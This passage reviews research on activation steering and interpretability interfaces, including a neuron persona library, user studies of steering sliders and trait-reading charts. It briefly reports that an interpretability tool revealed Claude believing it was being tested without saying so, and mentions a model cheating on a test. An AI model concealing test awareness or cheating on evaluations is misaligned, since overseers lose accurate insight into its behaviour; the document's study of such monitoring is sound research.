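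The *Neuron Persona Library* (2026), a public website, pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons hard, first up and then down, and asked the model who it was each time. The push started at 1.25 times the length of a typical residual vector and was reduced if the reply was incoherent. With one neuron pushed, the model said it was a smallpox virus. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or just under 4 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

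The site reports every attempt, so this rate isn't skewed by users choosing which transcripts to share. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when the software processed the same requests in different batches, although 536 of 580 clear personas remained. When the push is larger than the activation it alters, a strange identity in the reply is weak evidence that the neuron is related to viruses.

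### How developers use steering themselves

Developers mostly use steering to find out what causes a model's behaviour. In one experiment on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. Only one feature in each group affected the answer to a given question. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed to be about blue. The researchers multiplied each feature by a negative number to see which one affected the answer. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, giving it different information about them each time, and used the steering results as the correct answers for judging the descriptions. Someone browsing a public list would see the three similar descriptions without the steering results, and would have a one in three chance of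 guessing right.

An AI model has also used steering to repair another model. After someone asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, it found that Qwen often got stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, computed a direction from them, and edited Qwen's weights, which greatly improved its results. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, shows with three colleagues that the edit is equivalent to steering with a variable strength:

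h′ = h + (u · x)·v

Here v is the direction that isolates repetition, x is the layer's current activation, and u determines how strongly to push. The correction therefore adapts to the text as the model processes it, while an ordinary slider applies the strength the user sets. Training u improved the results further. A developer can test an edit like this on many problems with known answers before anyone uses the model, and users don't have to find the right setting.

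Much recent safety work on models' internals reads activations without changing them. Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). It revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift over the past year towards this kind of monitoring and towards tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

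Flaws in steering matter far less when a developer is tracing the causes of a model's behavior than when a user is trying to improve a chatbot's replies. If suppressing a feature stops a model from cheating on a test, the developer has learned something about why it cheated, even if the steered model now writes badly. The developer can also run the same prompts hundreds of times and discard the features that do nothing. A user with a slider usually has one question and one reply to judge, and needs the whole reply to be good.

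## Controlled studies in which people steered a model or saw its internal state

Benchmarks don't measure how well people use a steering slider, and the public demos recorded too little to show it. Since 2025, several research groups have given people a task and compared how they did with and without a tool that reads or changes a model's activations. In some studies people steered the model themselves, while in others, from the MIT Media Lab, they saw readings of a chatbot's traits but couldn't change them.

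### Choosing gifts and restaurants with a steered chatbot

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people in the US and Canada to choose a gift, plan a holiday, find a restaurant and pick recipes with a chatbot based on Gemma 2 9B. Each task had one steering vector, which moved the suggestions between two extremes, such as budget and luxury for gifts or touristy and hipster for holidays. For each task, the team trained a simple classifier to separate the activations for the two extremes and used its weights as the vector.

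Each person used a different interface for each task, for about five minutes. Only one of the four interfaces had no steering.

| Interface | How it set the steering strength | Match between replies and steering strength | Match between replies and the person's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No steering: people typed what they wanted | – | 0.11 |
| Select | People moved a slider from −100 to 100 at any time | 0.54 | 0.46 |
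| Calibrate | People chose between pairs of replies before the chat began | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Learn | The software inferred it from people's messages, such as complaints about price | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The last two columns are correlations, so 0 means no match and 1 a perfect one. People had rated their own preferences from 1 to 10 before they started. To find out what a reply expressed, the team compared it with Yelp reviews. For gifts, the calculation was:

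effect = cos(e, e₊) − cos(e, e₋)

Here e is the reply's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The symbols e₊ and e₋ are the average embeddings of reviews of expensive and cheap businesses, and cos measures how similar two embeddings are.

Replies matched people's preferences better with steering than without it, but steering may not explain all of the improvement. Replies matched preferences best with Calibrate, yet its steering strength was almost unrelated to what the replies expressed. One participant wanted luxury gifts, but calibration settled on 75 percent budget, and the participant had to ask repeatedly for things like "reputable or designer options". Typed requests like these probably produced part of the match.

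These corrections also show that users could still change the steered model's replies by typing, unlike in the game with Golden Gate Claude. Bo and colleagues considered this when they chose Gemma 2 9B, the only one of the five open models they tested in which a typed preference about cost significantly changed the steered replies.

The comparison also favoured steering in several ways. It scored only the preference the vector controlled, so a person who mentioned that their mother liked gardening could get a much better gift idea without improving the score. The correlations treat each reply as a separate observation, although replies to the same person probably resemble one another. The team calls the prompting interface a relatively weak baseline because it gave people no help in expressing their preferences.

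People's ratings of the interfaces did not differ significantly for satisfaction, sense of control or likelihood of using the chatbot again, but people expected the steered versions to be better at remembering their preferences. The team then identified each person's favourite steered version: Select for six people, Learn for five and Calibrate for three. These favourites beat the prompting interface on satisfaction, but the comparison favoured steering because the best of three ratings would usually be higher than a single one, even if all four interfaces were equally good.

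In interviews, people who liked the slider said they used it for one preference and typed the rest. Others preferred to let the software work out what they wanted, though one felt judged when Learn displayed its estimate. Another participant pointed out that a user and a chatbot may define a word differently, and thought choosing between replies avoided this problem. Calibrate let people judge a setting by examples instead of a label, which is useful when labels are unreliable. But two or three rounds of examples were too few to find the right strength reliably.

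### Letting the model suggest the sliders

People who search Neuronpedia for a feature have to know what they want to change. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) tested an interface for writers who may recognise a useful change only when they see it. When a user enters a prompt, the software generates 30 replies with Qwen3.5-4B and averages each reply's activations at layer 21. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages differ most. Another language model compares replies from opposite ends of each direction and writes a label, such as "Formality". The user gets one to three sliders and can type a word to create another.

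Each slider k sets a strength αₖ along a direction vₖ of length 1:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · Σₖ αₖvₖ

Multiplying by ‖h‖, the length of the activation, makes the steering strength relative to the activation, unlike Neuronpedia's raw strength values. The sliders run from −1.5 to 1.5, so at either end the added vector is 1.5 times as long as the activation. Louapre's best setting for the Eiffel Tower Llama was about half the activation's length.

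Sixteen people, all with some prompting experience, revised five drafts with the sliders and the same five by typing instructions to the same model. Half used the sliders first. Four tasks were the same for everyone, including a description of a night market and a message about a software crash, and each person chose the fifth. In the slider sessions, the researchers told people to rely on the sliders, although the full tool also accepts typed instructions.

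| Measure | Prompting | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand, median out of 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Effort, median out of 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration, median out of 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success, median out of 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Average minutes per task | 5.72 | 3.22 |
| Median revisions per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| People who found it less effort | 2 | 14 |
| People who preferred it overall | 5 | 11 |
| People who felt more in control with it | 7 | 9 |
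| People who would choose it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

Workload was much lower with the sliders. All 16 people reported less mental demand and less frustration, and all finished faster, taking 44 percent less time on average. The differences in overall preference and sense of control were small enough to be due to chance.

Prompting did not score significantly better on any measure, but participants valued it for changes that no slider offered. One liked having "the freedom to explain what exactly I want". Several wanted to use both methods together, because a slider for tone can't reorganise a message or correct a fact.

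The median rating was 5 out of 7 for how well the labels described what the sliders did, but 4.5 for whether the sliders changed nothing else. People seem to have taken side effects into account, since 13 of the 16 used a view that marks every change to the draft. Ordinary chat windows have no such view, and neither did Golden Gate Claude.

Everyone agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but all except one doubted they would have thought of those changes when writing a prompt. Mallavarapu and Gu take this as evidence that people recognised preferences they couldn't have put into words. However, people answered after seeing the sliders, and some of the sliders were fairly obvious. The prompt for the crash message already asked for something urgent, and its sliders were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness". More convincing evidence comes from participants who wrote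 down their intentions before they saw the labels. One wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't think how to describe this until a slider called "Dissonance" appeared.

The study relied on people's opinions of their own texts and had no independent raters. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) shows that human ratings are feasible on a large scale, as 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings of text steered towards different emotions. Their quality ratings had an average correlation of 0.776 with those of an automatic judge, but individual correlations ranged from 0.157 to 0.985. An automatic judge could replace human raters in many comparisons but mislead in others.

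### Whether people need steering or just a slider

Sliders may have saved effort because of how they look and respond, regardless of what they do inside the model. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) describes a system that turns preferences in a user's prompt into sliders, switches and menus without changing the model's activations. Its 12-person study compared these controls with plain prompting. According to Mallavarapu and Gu, this work shows that such controls can make it easier for people to adjust preferences they have already named.

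DimSteer's comparison can't show whether any advantage came from steering or from the sliders, because the prompting interface had no sliders. A fairer test would give the prompting interface an identical slider that rewrites the prompt, for example by inserting "slightly more formal". If people found both sliders equally easy to use and the texts were equally good, steering would offer them no advantage.

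Mallavarapu and Gu tested one alternative source of labels, the commercial chat model GPT-5.6 Luna. They showed eight more people a list of possible sliders from DimSteer and another from GPT-5.6 Luna for each shared task. Participants chose DimSteer's list in 21 of 32 comparisons. Participants found individual labels from both sources useful about equally often (81 percent for DimSteer and 84 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna), but DimSteer's labels were more often both useful and unexpected (29 percent versus 17 percent). Nobody moved a slider, so the test compared ideas for controls, not the controls themselves.

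Even less is known about how well ordinary people could use the SAE features that most public demos offered. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a tool for finding, testing and steering with such features. The 12 people who tried it were all computer science students who had taken part in language model research and had some understanding of SAEs.

### Showing people a chatbot's traits

Users might not need to steer a model if they could see from its activations how it was likely to behave. For *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) recruited 80 US adults to design an emotional support chatbot by writing its system prompt. Participants predicted how strongly the prompt would bring out traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy, then talked to the chatbot for ten minutes. Before the chat, 42 of them saw a circular chart of the traits indicated by the model's activations,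 and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

The team computed a direction for each trait from contrasting replies. A prompt's reading is the component of its last token's activation along that direction.

People misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy, honesty and humour than the readings indicated, and less sycophancy and seriousness. Their predictions still tended to rise and fall with the readings for every trait, so they had some sense of what their prompts would do. Some of the error may come from converting people's coarse ratings to match the readings. The readings were also less dependable for some traits. When another model wrote test prompts asking for different levels of a trait, the requested level accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the readings for the best trait but only 34 percent for hallucination.

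After the chat, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 (a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, or Cohen's d). They rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their desire to see it again at 6.05. One said the experience "opened my eyes to how ai works a bit more".

The chart did not noticeably change what people did. They wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their prompt, against 1.58 without the chart, and their finished chatbots had similar readings. They also felt no better able to predict unwanted behaviour. The chart may have given one participant a useful warning. It indicated that honesty was not a priority, although the prompt had asked for it, and the chatbot then gave false information.

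The effect on trust is less certain than the headline result suggests. It was one of ten comparisons and only just reached statistical significance. Trust also did not rise significantly more during the session among people with the chart than among those without it.

### Following a conversation as it changes

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested whether seeing readings of a chatbot's neural activations helps people judge it more accurately. Each of 246 people had two ten-minute conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, which played a helpful assistant in one and an outspoken role-playing character in the other. Nobody saw readings in the first conversation. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to see no readings, 85 to see a chart of readings based only on the system prompt, and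 80 to see a chart that updated after every message and highlighted the largest shift.

After each conversation, people rated the chatbot on six traits. The researchers put the ratings r and the average readings b on the same scale from −1 to 1 and calculated each person's error:

E = √( ⅙ · Σₜ (rₜ − bₜ)² )

In the first conversation, the average error was between 0.6 and 0.7. People's ratings after talking to the chatbot were further from the readings than their predictions had been. In the second conversation, errors were 0.36 standard deviations smaller among people with either chart than among those without one. This means a randomly chosen person with a chart would make a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60 percent of the time. Errors were also 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the live chart than with the fixed one. The charts helped mainly with the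 role-playing character, whose readings also shifted more in simulated conversations.

People without a chart became more confident but not more accurate. By the end of the study, they rated their ability to predict the model 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale and their trust 0.27 points higher. People with charts showed no significant increase in either rating. This suggests that the charts limited overconfidence, although finding a significant rise in only one group is weaker evidence than comparing the two groups' changes directly.

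The main problem is that the researchers measured accuracy against the same readings that the charts displayed, so people with the live chart had already seen the numbers that made up the correct answer. Karny and colleagues reply that people still had to combine the readings from a whole conversation and could not just copy one. That is true, but the study still measured how well people learned what the chart indicated, which may not match how the chatbot behaved.

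One participant had the live chart but preferred to judge the text, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible score for empathy. The average reading was −0.38, on the unempathetic side, so the study counts this score as a large error, though the researchers acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. Whether the participant or the chart was wrong depends on whether a reading can reveal coldness before it shows in the text.

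The researchers had checked that the readings followed the trait levels requested in test prompts, and three people confirmed that a sample of those prompts expressed roughly the intended levels. Independent raters would need to score the replies themselves to settle cases like this one. The readings may also miss some changes. In simulations with the assistant, messages designed to make it empathetic raised the empathy reading by 0.66, but messages designed to make it sycophantic raised the sycophancy reading by only 0.06.

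Neuronpedia announced a public version, the Drift Calibrator, on 15 October 2026. The site's Assistant Axis demo already showed how far a conversation had moved along one scale, but Karny and colleagues argue that people need to see several traits to form a rounded judgement. Neuronpedia lists the Drift Calibrator as interface research and gives no usage figures. Visitors who feel that it has improved their judgement can't easily check, because the researchers could see the benefit in the experiment only by comparing groups.

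### Why enthusiasm is a poor guide to performance

The four main studies measured different things, and good results on one measure did not guarantee good results on another.

| Study | People | Liking and effort | Trust, control or confidence | Accuracy or task result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | 14 | No significant difference in satisfaction | No significant difference in felt control | Replies closer to stated preferences |
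| Mallavarapu and Gu | 16 | Much less effort with sliders | Split on which gave more control | Faster, with similar self-rated success |
| Karny and colleagues, 2025 | 80 | Chart rated very helpful | Trust higher with the chart | Similar chatbots |
| Karny and colleagues, 2026 | 246 | Both charts similarly usable | Confidence rose only without a chart | Ratings closer to the readings |

In the 80-person study, people praised the chart and wanted to use it again, but they ended up with chatbots much like everyone else's. If the chart had been a public demo, its users' posts would have made it look like a success. Praise for a steering demo doesn't show that it improved the model's answers, because visitors can enjoy seeing inside a model, and learn from it, without getting better answers. In the 246-person study, trust and confidence rose even among people who had seen no readings, so some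 of the goodwill towards a demo may come from spending time with a chatbot.

Someone who trusts an emotional support chatbot more after seeing a chart of its traits may be slower to question bad advice, even though the chatbot is no better. Similarly, a user who turns up an "honesty" slider might stop checking facts. In research on placebo controls, settings sometimes pleased people even when they did nothing.

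Subjective measures are still useful. If the aim is to make editing less tiring, DimSteer's effort ratings measure the right thing. Karny and colleagues report that TalkTuner, an earlier dashboard that let people see and change a model's internal representation of them, improved users' experience and their sense of transparency. These are real benefits, but they don't establish that people controlled the model more accurately.

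The two steering studies were too small to settle several of the questions they examined. If 8 of 16 people would choose sliders for their own writing, the true share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 75 percent. Equal success ratings also don't establish that sliders and prompts work equally well, because a study that compares 16 people's scores under two conditions is likely to detect only differences of around three quarters of a standard deviation or more.

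Mistakes also mattered little in these tasks. A gift suggestion or a description of a thunderstorm has no single correct answer, and a user can easily discard a bad one. Nobody had to keep facts accurate while changing the style, which Goodfire's pirate feature had failed to do, or keep a model safe while someone attacked it. Bo and colleagues steered only one preference at a time because stronger or combined steering could make the model unstable. Both teams used small open models, and a larger model might follow a short written request well enough to make a slider unnecessary.

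In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied how people respond to a steered model they use every day. They randomly assigned participants to models steered, at different strengths, to seek or avoid a relationship with the user, and followed them over 20 daily sessions. The effects depended on how strongly the researchers steered the model and how long participants had been using it. Because the researchers chose the strength, it is still an open question whether people with their own slider would settle on a setting that was good for them.
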